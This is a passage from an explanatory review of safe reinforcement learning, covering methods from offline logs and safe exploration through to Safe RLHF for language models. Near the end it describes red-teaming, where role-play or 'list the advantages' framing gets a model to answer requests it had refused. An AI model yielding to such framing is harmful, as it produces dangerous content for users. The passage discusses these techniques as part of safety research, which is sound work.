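If the driving log had come from a car on a real road, it could have included up to 5,000 dangerous approaches to other vehicles. Labelling the log adds no more, but whether the existing ones count as harm from collecting labels depends on why the log exists. The project didn't cause the harm in recordings that would exist anyway, such as dashboard-camera footage or hospital records. If a developer runs a reckless robot to obtain unsafe examples, its accidents count as much as those during online label collection, even though they happen earlier.

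The logs in these experiments are mostly of the second kind, though they come from simulators. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) used 20,000 recorded segments per task. In one task, a simulated ball has to run while staying under a safety limit. At the strictest setting, 15,955 of the segments exceeded the limit, far more than a careful operator would have allowed.

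### Learning from good and bad rollouts

Some methods skip the cost model and train the policy directly on labelled rollouts. In Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, the method TraC first sorts the log. Safe rollouts with high reward are desirable, while unsafe ones and the safe ones with the lowest reward are undesirable. TraC then trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate the whole log, and gives each rollout the score

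$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. The score is positive if the new policy $\pi$ is more likely than the reference to repeat the rollout's actions. A logistic function turns the score into a probability that the rollout is desirable. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and 20 steps, a policy that is 10% more likely to take each action gives the rollout a probability of 87%, and one that is 10% less likely gives it 11%. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the sorting.

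The researchers tested TraC on 38 simulated tasks in three groups. The table shows average reward and cost, with costs scaled so that 1 is the limit.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium robots: reward, cost | Bullet robots: reward, cost | Driving: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the whole log | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitate only the safe rollouts | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
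| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |

TraC stayed within the limit on every Bullet and driving task, but not on every Safety-Gymnasium task. It needed both desirable and undesirable rollouts. When it learned only from undesirable ones, it earned very little reward and sometimes had a high cost, because those rollouts show what to avoid but not what to do instead.

TraC's safety labels came from the benchmark's own cost function. The 2025 PreSa study by Gong, Varakantham and Kumar also used real people, who watched pairs of recorded clips of a simulated car at an intersection or making a U-turn. They chose the clip in which the car did the task better and separately marked each clip safe or unsafe. People then judged the finished policies without knowing which method had produced which rollout. They rated 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for a method that first learned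 reward and cost models and 77% for a policy trained only on overall preferences, with no separate safety labels.

The safety labels helped, but the best policy was still unsafe in about one rollout in seven. The test was small, with ten rollouts from each of three training runs. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in learned reward and cost models build up over long tasks, which would favour training the policy directly. But developers who do that have no cost model to inspect, or to reuse on another robot as Chirra and colleagues did.

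PreSa didn't need a huge number of labels. Across the eight Bullet tasks, with a script as labeller, its average cost was twice the limit with 100 labelled pairs of clips, slightly above the limit with 500, and within it with 2,000. Wrong labels were a bigger problem. In the ball-running task, the cost rose from 0.09 of the limit with correct safety labels to 0.92 with 20% of them flipped and 1.49 with 30% flipped.

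People may not have to mark individual clips. *OSIL* (2026) starts from a set of rollouts that people did not prefer and trains a cost model to estimate how likely a state and action are to be non-preferred.

### What a careful log leaves out

Suppose careful operators steer the robot around the platform for 10,000 steps and it falls once. A cost model that labels every step safe is right 99.99% of the time. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the steps for testing, there is a 20% chance that the fall is among them, which leaves the model no unsafe example to train on. Otherwise the test set contains no fall, so the developers can't check whether the model would recognise one. At one fall per 10,000 steps, collecting as many unsafe examples as the Pong blocker learned from would take 1.2 million steps, or about 270 hours of labelling at the same speed.

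The new policy also visits places the operators did not. Suppose they always avoided one corner, but the policy finds a shortcut across it and spends 500 of every 10,000 steps there. The cost model's training data includes nothing like the corner, so the model may well predict a cost near zero. If 2% of the steps there end in a fall, the robot falls ten times in 10,000 steps, while the estimate from the log is one. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the policy close to the operators' behaviour, but small departures add up. A policy with a 1% chance per step of doing something unfamiliar has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

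Careful supervision can also make a dangerous state look safe. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the last recorded state is free of any violation, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. An algorithm can look for them by working backwards from violations with the rule

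$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Let $h$ be 1 for an unsafe state and −1 for a safe one. If every action in the next state $s'$ leads to a violation, $Q_h$ is close to 1 there and, with $\gamma=0.99$, also close to 1 for the step before. High values therefore spread back to the states from which the robot can no longer stop. If the log contains no violations, $h$ and $Q_h$ are −1 everywhere, and the algorithm treats every recorded state as one from which the robot can stay safe.

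Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. A method passed a task if its average total cost per run was no more than 10. None passed more than three tasks, and one of them, FISOR, passed none. They added their own system, PROCO, in which a language model writes a cost function from a verbal description of the rule. PROCO makes the function stricter than the rule by also counting states near a danger as unsafe. It then uses a world model trained on the log to simulate how the agent could reach those states. With PROCO, FISOR passed 15 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost per run fell from about 107 to 6. Its reward, on a scale where 1 is the best in the log, fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

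PROCO still needed some violations, because the researchers kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check that the written cost function recognised them. The rules in these tasks concern hazards and speeds, which a programmer could also have coded. If people could recognise violations of a rule but not easily describe the rule, the language model would have less information to work from. The researchers also put back 10%, 20% or 50% of the unsafe data, and PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone. The choice between the two methods became a trade-off between safety and reward only when all the unsafe data was restored.

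### Going online after training on a log

Developers can also train an agent on the log first and then let it continue learning in the real environment. *Recovery RL* (2020) describes an agent that first learns from recorded data where violations tend to happen, then starts on its task. One policy pursues the reward, and when a violation is likely, a second takes over and steers the agent back to safety. The method balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

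In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an agent trains a *safety critic* on one task and then uses it while learning another. The critic estimates how likely an action is to eventually lead to failure. The agent has to try unsafe actions during the first task to train the critic, so the method helps only if failures are less harmful there or if one critic serves many later tasks.

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, counted violations after the switch to online training. A simulated arm had to lift objects out of boxes without touching the sides. The log contained a million steps by a script with random noise in its movements, and each step was labelled for touching the box and for success. SAFER used the log to learn a set of movements in which safe ones are likely and unsafe ones unlikely. On six tasks, the agent then learned for 50,000 steps to combine these movements, with no safety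 labels and only a signal for whether it had completed the task.

The table compares it with an agent trained from scratch and with PARROT, which learns its movements only from good behaviour. Each cell gives the number of violations in the 50,000 steps and the success rate.

| Task | From nothing | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 (0%) | 6,332 (0%) | 610 (21%) |
| 2 | 876 (0%) | 307 (13%) | 51 (87%) |
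| 3 | 1,055 (0%) | 13 (26%) | 10 (89%) |
| 4 | 2,736 (0%) | 541 (16%) | 455 (28%) |
| 5 | 2,188 (0%) | 2,414 (34%) | 1,707 (54%) |
| 6 | 756 (2%) | 932 (6%) | 7 (83%) |
| All six | 9,656 | 10,539 | 2,840 |

SAFER had 71% fewer violations than the agent trained from scratch. The true advantage is probably larger, since that agent had hardly learned the tasks after 50,000 steps and would have kept touching the boxes with more training. But the benefit varied by task, from about a hundred times fewer violations on tasks 3 and 6 to only 22% fewer on task 5.

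PARROT did worse than training from scratch on three tasks. Slack and colleagues explain that a model trained only on good behaviour can wrongly rate unfamiliar actions, including unsafe ones, as likely. When they tested PARROT on held-out unsafe actions, it rated many of them as likely. Using records of only safe behaviour can therefore make later training more dangerous.

SAFER's learned movements stay fixed during online training, so its agent can't forget them, unlike the Pong agent, which forgot its caution. But it also can't correct any movements that turn out to be unsafe in the new task.

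If someone made the log to supply safety labels, its violations count toward the total. SAFER avoided about 6,800 violations across the six tasks. If 1% of the million logged steps had touched a box, the log would contain 10,000 violations, and the developers would need to use SAFER on about nine such tasks to avoid as many. Slack and colleagues list the need for recorded failures as a limitation when no past failures exist and nobody can simulate them.

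### Checking the policy before it runs

Before deployment, the developers want to know how often the new policy will break the rules, and they have only the old data. The standard estimate weights each logged rollout by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it:

$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C(\tau_i)\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

$C(\tau_i)$ is the total cost of rollout $i$. Suppose the robot reaches a fork, the operators turned left in all 1,000 logged rollouts without an accident, and the new policy turns right 30% of the time. Every logged rollout gets a weight of 0.7 and a cost of 0, so the estimated cost is 0 no matter how dangerous the right turn is. The problem is detectable here because the weights should average 1, but in a task with hundreds of steps, the weights vary so much between rollouts that a missing 30% is hard to notice. The estimate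 fails in the same places as the cost model, so it can't serve as an independent check on the model.

In the published experiments, the researchers avoid this by running the finished policy in the simulator. Gelo and colleagues ran 1,000 test rollouts, and Xue and colleagues ran 20 per training run. On a real robot, any violations in these tests would add to the exposure, and a short test is weak evidence of safety. A policy that breaks the rules in one rollout out of ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a violation.

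The PreSa study offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let $\hat F$ measure how well the policy agrees with the safety labels on $N$ logged segments, and let $F$ be the same measure for all segments that the source of the log could have produced. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

$$|F-\hat F|\le 2\,\mathfrak R_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}} ,$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ grows with the flexibility of the policy network. For 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.01. Gong and colleagues conclude that a policy that is safe on the log will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. This doesn't follow, because $F$ describes segments from the same source as the log, and the deployed policy produces its own. More data shrinks the bound without adding any right turns.

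*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) combines comparisons of which of two logged segments is safer with yes-or-no labels on a random sample of logged rollouts. The random sample allows an exact statistical test. For example, if people label 300 rollouts out of 10,000 and find none unsafe, the developers can be 95% confident that the whole log contains fewer than about 100 unsafe ones. This helps them choose which rollouts to train on, but the limit applies only to what the operators did.

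## Can an agent learn the limits without crossing them?

An agent can learn its limits without crossing them if it starts with a source of safety knowledge other than labels on its past actions. That source may be a rule, such as "slower is safer", or a person who can judge an action before the agent tries it. Several algorithms have proofs that the agent stays safe while it learns, but each proof holds only if the knowledge it relies on is correct.

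### Two environments the agent can't tell apart

Two environments can be identical except for one action, which is safe and earns a bonus in the first but is a violation in the second. Until the agent tries that action, everything it observes and every label it receives is the same in both, so the probability $p$ that it ever tries the action is also the same. It therefore commits a violation with probability $p$ in the unsafe environment and misses the bonus with probability $1-p$ in the safe one. If the developers accept at most a 1% chance of a violation, the agent will miss the bonus at least 99% of the time in the safe environment. Collecting more labels doesn't help as long as people label only what the agent has done.

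Luo and Ma (2021) argue in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that constrained algorithms that observe an action's safety cost only after taking it can't train without violations, because they learn what is unsafe by comparing safe and unsafe runs. Even on a task with only two state variables, keeping a pole above the horizontal, the methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs.

RLSF, the algorithm from Chirra and colleagues, has the same gap. For a state and action that never appeared in a labelled segment, its ideal estimate is undefined (zero divided by zero), so the neural network generalises from similar pairs. This also relies on outside knowledge, the unstated assumption that similar actions are about equally safe.

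### Trading labels for violations

Suppose a delivery robot has 200 speed settings and only the lowest 180 are safe, but the agent doesn't know this. If the agent assumes nothing about how the speeds are related, it has to try all 200 to learn which are safe, and it commits 20 violations.

Suppose the developers know that if one speed is safe, every lower speed is too. The agent can climb one setting at a time from the slowest until it reaches the first unsafe one, 181. It can also repeatedly halve the range, trying 100, 150, 175, 188, 181, 178, 179 and 180, with violations at 188 and 181. As a compromise, it can climb by 20 settings, then 19, then 18 and so on until its first violation, then return to the last safe speed and climb one setting at a time.

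| What the developers know | Strategy | Labels | Violations | Violations at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try every speed | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Slower is safer | Climb one setting at a time | 181 | 1 | 1 |
| Slower is safer | Climb in shrinking jumps | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Slower is safer | Halve the range | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Slower is safer, and a person can judge untried speeds | Halve the range by asking | 8 | 0 | 0 |

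The worst case is a robot that has no safe speed. If the agent can rely only on its own experience, it can use fewer labels and risk more violations, or use more labels and risk fewer. If it can ask before it acts, it needs few labels and commits no violations.

### Asking about actions nobody has taken

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proposes SABRE, an algorithm that can ask a person between runs whether an action would be safe in a state the agent has already been in, even if the agent did something else there. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot must not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's belongings. If the robot turned round near the stairs, the owner can say that driving forward would have been unsafe. The owner doesn't have to react in real time, unlike a person who blocks actions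 during a run.

The developers have to supply a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate cost functions that includes the true one. Each candidate marks every state and action as safe or unsafe. The developers also have to supply a policy that is always safe, such as standing still, ending the run or handing control to an expert.

Each label rules out some candidates. The ones that remain are

$$\mathcal V(\mathcal D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f \text{ agrees with every label in } \mathcal D\}.$$

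The robot may take an action only if it is safe under all remaining candidates, or if the always-safe policy would take it. In the speed example, the candidates are the possible cut-offs. After the labels "100 is safe" and "188 is unsafe", speeds 101 to 187 could still be safe or unsafe, so the robot may use speeds up to 100.

SABRE then looks for states where the candidates disagree. It rewards an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for reaching them and restricts the algorithm to policies already shown to be safe. The robot runs the resulting policy, and the person labels the uncertain actions in the states it reached. After several rounds of this, SABRE recalculates which policies are safe and lets the robot go further. SABRE repeats this whole process once for each step in a run, because each repetition settles which actions are safe one step further from the start. It trains the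 robot on the actual task only after the last repetition.

A simpler method would be to pursue the task from the start, switch to the safe policy whenever the candidates disagree, and ask the person afterwards. Bennett and colleagues explain that the agent wouldn't seek out uncertain states this way, so they can't bound how long it would take to learn or how many questions it would need to ask.

SABRE guarantees with certainty that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, because every policy it runs is safe according to all remaining candidate safety functions, including the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's. For runs of $H$ steps, the number of labels grows roughly as $H^2\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the number of runs grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to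 0.01 therefore requires at least ten times as many runs but only about twice as many labels.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps per run and four possible actions. A low-reward path revealed a lot about safety, and a high-reward path revealed little. SABRE took the low-reward path first and eventually performed about as well as PPO, which trained without a safety limit. Over 7,000 runs it took no unsafe actions, while PPO took many. SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the states and actions it encountered.

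### Staying safe for the rest of the run

SABRE needs a safe action in every state. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that even a Formula One driver has no safe action at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. The labeller could prevent the crash by marking the earlier acceleration as unsafe, but they would have to predict that it would make the crash unavoidable.

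Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, calculates ahead instead. It requires every step from now to the end of the run to be safe with high probability. It gives each state and action a score $f$, a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and assumes that the probability of a "safe" label is

$$\mu(f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}} .$$

The developers also supply a cautious policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, under which the car's situation can change only a little from one step to the next. The more the agent departs from this policy, the faster things can change. This limits how far the score can fall. The agent takes an action only if

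$$\ell(s_t,a_t)-\mathcal F_t\ \ge\ z,$$

where $\ell$ is a low estimate of the current score, $\mathcal F_t$ is the largest possible fall in the score before the end of the run, and $z$ is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose the developers want a 99% chance that all of the next 50 steps are safe. Each step then needs about a 99.98% chance of being safe, which requires a score of about 8.5. (The published theorem combines the steps using $1-\mu(z)$ instead of $\mu(z)$, which looks like a mistake.) If the low estimate of the score is 10 and even cautious driving could lower the score by 0.02 per step, it could fall to 9 over the 50 steps. The agent can use the 0.5 above the required score to drive less cautiously.

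Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The table gives each agent's average number of unsafe actions and its reward as a share of what an agent that ignores safety earned.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Models safety with a linear formula | 0.73 | 18.3 |
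| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The agent that checked only the current step sometimes slipped into a place where it had no safe action left. LoBiSaRL avoided this but earned less reward. It had no violations in 100 grids, which gives 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 3% of such grids. However, the researchers generated the grids with the kind of formula that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

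LoBiSaRL receives each label only after the agent has acted, but the two-environment argument doesn't prove that the agent must cross the limits to learn them. The features let LoBiSaRL predict whether an untried action is safe, so it doesn't have to treat the two environments as equally likely.

### A measured margin is worth more than a yes

An agent needs less outside knowledge if it can measure how safe an action was. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an option $x$ and measures its value $f(x)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one option that the developers know to be safe. It also needs a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change. If the agent has learned $f(x)$ to within $\varepsilon$, it can conclude that another option $x'$ is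 safe when

$$f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h ,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two options.

In the speed example, let $f$ be the distance in centimetres between the robot's stopping point and an obstacle. Suppose it is 179 at setting 1 and falls by 1 with each setting, so that it reaches 0 at setting 180. The developers know only that it can't fall by more than 2 per setting. If the measurements are exact, the first one shows that all settings up to 90 are safe. The agent then measures at 90, finds a margin of 90, and can move up to 135. After nine measurements it stops at 179, with no violations, because the margin there is 1 and could fall by 2 at the next setting. If the measurements could be wrong by up to 5, it would stop at 174.

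With only a yes-or-no label, the agent could not have left setting 1 and been certain of staying safe, because "safe" could mean a margin of 179 or of 0. Bennett and colleagues give an example in which the developers know that a straight boundary separates a cluster of safe states from a cluster of unsafe ones. Yes-or-no labels show only that the boundary is somewhere between the clusters. With measured values, the agent can fit a line and estimate where that line crosses zero, even if the measurements are noisy and the labels are exact.

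People can also give numerical labels. One test of SafeOpt used film ratings from one to five, and the algorithm had to avoid recommending films below the average rating. It very rarely recommended one. Yes-or-no labels are easier to collect but harder to extrapolate from.

SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every option. Among the safe options, it considers those that could be the best or could show that others are safe, and it tries the most uncertain of these. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one close to the best it can reach safely. That option may not be the best overall. If settings 60 to 65 made the robot shake dangerously, the agent would never learn that the settings above them were safe.

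Another test used recordings of muscle activity from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with injured spinal cords. Poor electrode settings are often painful. An algorithm with no safety constraint soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings it could reach.

The proof also requires a bound on the *RKHS norm* of $f$, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they know about a machine. They also found that earlier implementations replaced SafeOpt's calculated safety margins with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee. In simulations, both the rule of thumb and too low a bound led to violations. But *On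 Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the agent can get stuck if the bound is set very high.

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, relies only on the limit $L$ and a maximum measurement error, as in the speed calculation. Engineers can often derive $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. But a value that is too low is dangerous. If the developers had assumed that the robot's margin falls by at most 0.5 per setting, the first measurement would have certified all 200 settings as safe.

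Others estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this without requiring a bound in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof that its algorithm is safe. But the data come only from options the agent has tried, and the function could change slowly there and sharply just beyond. By the two-environment argument, no amount of such data can rule this out, so any such proof needs some assumption about untried options.

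### When the danger is known but the physics is not

Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, is for when developers can say which states are unsafe but not which actions lead to them. When balancing a pole, for example, any position below the horizontal is unsafe, but a pole above it may already be falling too fast for the agent to stop it.

CRABS avoids both kinds of state with a *barrier certificate*, a function $h$ that satisfies three conditions:

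$$h(s_0)\ge 0,\qquad h(s)<0\ \text{ for every unsafe } s,\qquad h(s)\ge 0\ \Rightarrow\ h(s')\ge 0 .$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is any state that could follow $s$ under the policy. The agent starts in the region where $h$ is at least zero, which contains no unsafe states, and can't leave it. Since nobody knows exactly what follows each state, CRABS learns a model from experience and requires the last condition for every next state that is possible under the model.

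Training starts from a policy that is safe but gets almost no reward. CRABS runs this policy, fits the model to the results, trains a neural network to serve as $h$, and improves the policy inside the certified region. To explore, it generates several slightly random actions and takes one that keeps the agent in the region. If none does, it takes the certified policy's action instead. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, the region grows.

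CRABS had no violations on four tasks with a pole, while earlier methods had hundreds. Two of the earlier methods, Recovery RL and the safety critic from *Learning to be Safe*, also started with 40,000 recorded steps, and their violation counts exclude the unsafe steps in that data. SAC, whose only safety mechanism is a penalty, earned more reward than CRABS on two of the tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced CRABS's learned certificate with a handwritten one, the agent earned little reward and often violated the safety limits.

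Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee for CRABS. It estimates the model's uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, and the networks could all be wrong in the same way. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and they expect that learning a good enough model of a more complex system would take much more data. Developers also have to write down what is unsafe, which the human labels were supposed to provide. Instead, they could train a cost model on simulated or recorded behaviour, but the certificate would then protect the agent only from dangers the cost model detects.

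### When both are known

If developers know the limits and have a fairly accurate model of the machine, they can use a *safety filter*. The filter calculates whether a proposed action could lead to a violation and, if so, replaces it with the closest safe action. A blocker makes the same kind of decision by imitating a person.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight whose edges lay slightly outside the permitted area. Fifty times a second, a safety filter planned 20 steps ahead and allowed an action only if the drone could still reach a state from which it could stay safe. The agent also lost reward each time the filter corrected it, and every run began in a state from which the drone could stay safe. In a second experiment, they trained a controller in a simulation of a real drone's software and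 then flew it on the drone. The table shows the share of training steps that broke a limit, with ranges covering different penalty sizes.

| Training environment | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 67.0% to 82.8% | 0.22% to 0.23% |
| Simulation of the real drone | 14.3% to 47.7% | 2.7% to 11.9% |

The filter didn't eliminate violations, partly because the researchers let it exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution. In the second experiment, they added random variation to the simulation. On the real drone, the model's largest error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter to expect an error of at most 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. On some steps, the error was therefore larger than the filter assumed.

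In the first experiment, training with the filter also let the drone reach 80% of its final score in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed, though each step took about five times as long to compute. When the filter corrected both agents in the tests, the drone's best score was 214 out of a possible 250, compared with 210 for the best ordinary agent. But the drone had come to depend on the filter. Without it, that score fell to 31, and every agent broke the limits.

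### When the outside knowledge is wrong

SABRE's guarantee depends on a person being able to judge whether an action is safe before the agent takes it. The owner of a cleaning robot can look at a photo and say that driving forward would damage a cord. But if the action is a list of forces on a robot arm's joints, nobody can tell from the numbers what will happen. The person would need to see a prediction of the arm's movement, which one 2026 system for teleoperated robots provides, and an inaccurate prediction could lead them to misjudge the action.

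The person must also never be wrong, because SABRE permanently rules out any candidate that contradicts a label. If the true cut-off is 180 but the person says that speed 190 is safe, SABRE rules out 180. The agent then concludes that every speed up to 190 is safe, including the unsafe speeds from 181 to 190, and asks no further questions about them.

A wrong set of candidates does similar damage. Suppose the robot shakes dangerously at speeds 60 to 65, but the developers assume that slower is always safer. After the label "100 is safe", all the candidates agree that speeds 60 to 65 are safe, so the agent uses those speeds without asking about them. It receives no cost signal from the environment, so it can't learn from the violations. An agent that climbed one setting at a time would have one violation at 60 and then stay at 59, giving up more than a hundred safe speeds. Bennett and colleagues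 call the need for a correct set of candidates a major limitation.

Developers can reduce this risk by allowing more candidates, but the agent then needs more labels. SABRE's bound on the number of labels grows in proportion to the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. The VC dimension is 1 if a single cut-off separates safe speeds from unsafe ones, and 200 if any combination of the 200 speeds could be safe. In the second case, a label for one speed gives no information about the others, so the person has to judge all 200.

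A less demanding check is for the agent to ask some questions whose answers it already considers settled. If it asked about 10 different speeds chosen at random from 1 to 100, it would have a 48% chance of including at least one of the six dangerous speeds. With 50 questions, the chance would be 99%.

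## What is exposed when the agent is a language model?

A *language model* is a program that writes text in reply to a request (a *prompt*). Unlike a robot's fall, which does damage even when nobody is watching, an unsafe sentence does harm only if someone reads it. A language model can therefore produce thousands of dangerous answers during label collection that only the labellers see. This exposure does so little harm that developers provoke unsafe answers on purpose. The harm can be greater when the model can also run programs or log in to other computers, because its unsafe acts can then affect people outside the developer's own systems.

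### How Safe RLHF collects labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used constrained reinforcement learning to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, and paid annotators labelled them. The annotators first marked each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

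Rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is more harmless. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall ranking, the annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time. With separate rankings, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements, whereas the two people who labelled simulated driving disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that showed something unsafe.

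The cost model $C$ learns from both the yes-or-no labels and the harmlessness rankings. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ the less harmful one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% probability of being unsafe according to the model, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% probability.

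Dai and colleagues first wrote a hard constraint that every answer have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier like the one in RLSF. The limit was −3 in the second and third rounds. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and the tenth has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets the limit.

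### Unsafe answers on purpose

Each round used answers from the latest version of the model, so the share of unsafe answers fell as training went on. The table is calculated from the counts of answer pairs that Dai and colleagues published. An answer counts once for every pair it appears in.

| Round | Prompts written to attack the model | Pairs with two safe answers | Share of answers labelled unsafe |
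|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41% | 51% |
| 2 | 464 | 62% | 30% |
| 3 | 636 | 83% | 11% |

On a separate set of test prompts, annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Many of these prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers, so neither figure shows how often the models give harmful answers in ordinary use.

Unsafe examples become scarce as the model improves, as they did with the cautious Pong agent, but Dai and colleagues could easily find more. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to make the latest model misbehave, a practice called *red-teaming*, and added the prompts that worked. For example, a model that refused a direct question might answer if the researcher asked it to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Nobody has to block a written answer, whereas the reckless agent that Saunders and colleagues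 suggested would have needed a person to block its actions.

The prompts had about four answers each, which implies that the three rounds produced roughly 19,000 unsafe answers. These did no damage outside the project, whereas 19,000 violations by a robot would be a disaster. The model also wrote many more answers during reinforcement learning, but the cost model scored those and no person had to read them.

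Unsafe answers can still reach the public if developers release their training data. Dai and colleagues released their data, including the red-teaming prompts, so that others could study safety training. They acknowledge that someone could reverse the objective and use the data to train a model to give unsafe answers.

### What later methods changed

Most of the later methods change how developers use the labels, not how they collect them. *Safe RLHF* gives no formal assurance about how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides this assurance with a cost model trained on existing harmfulness labels, so the assurance depends on the quality of those labels. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the computation needed to train separate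 models for reward, cost and answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the ranking forces the cost model to score one answer in a pair as less safe even when both are harmless. Both answers were harmless in 83% of the pairs in the third round, so the problem grows as the language model becomes safer.

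The rankings seem to add something that yes-or-no labels lack. Li and colleagues trained a language model with four methods and measured how often its answers were judged more harmless than the original model's. RLSF won 54% of the time, Safe RLHF 77%, and their own method, which also learns from comparisons, 82%. An agent trained only to be helpful won 61%, more than RLSF. Li and colleagues explain that RLSF was designed for robots, which usually collide more when they go faster, whereas a helpful answer is often harmless too.

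Reusing labels spreads the exposure over many projects, as Reddy and colleagues proposed for their world model. But the labels describe the failures of the models that wrote the answers, and newer models may fail in other ways. Developers also need new labels when they add a new kind of input. For example, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the separate safety and helpfulness labels to questions about images.

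### Annotators and users

Most of the remaining harm falls on the people who read the unsafe answers. The 14 categories include child abuse and terrorism. Dai and colleagues worked with a labelling firm, which kept 70 of about 200 candidates after testing them. If 70 people shared 19,000 unsafe answers equally, each would have read about 270, and more if several people labelled the same answer. The firm's reviewers then checked the work, and the researchers examined at least a tenth of every batch.

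The annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average. They worked eight-hour weekdays, and the project held regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. Dai and colleagues recognised the risk but report no measurements of the annotators' mental health, so it is unknown how much harm the reading did or whether the meetings helped.

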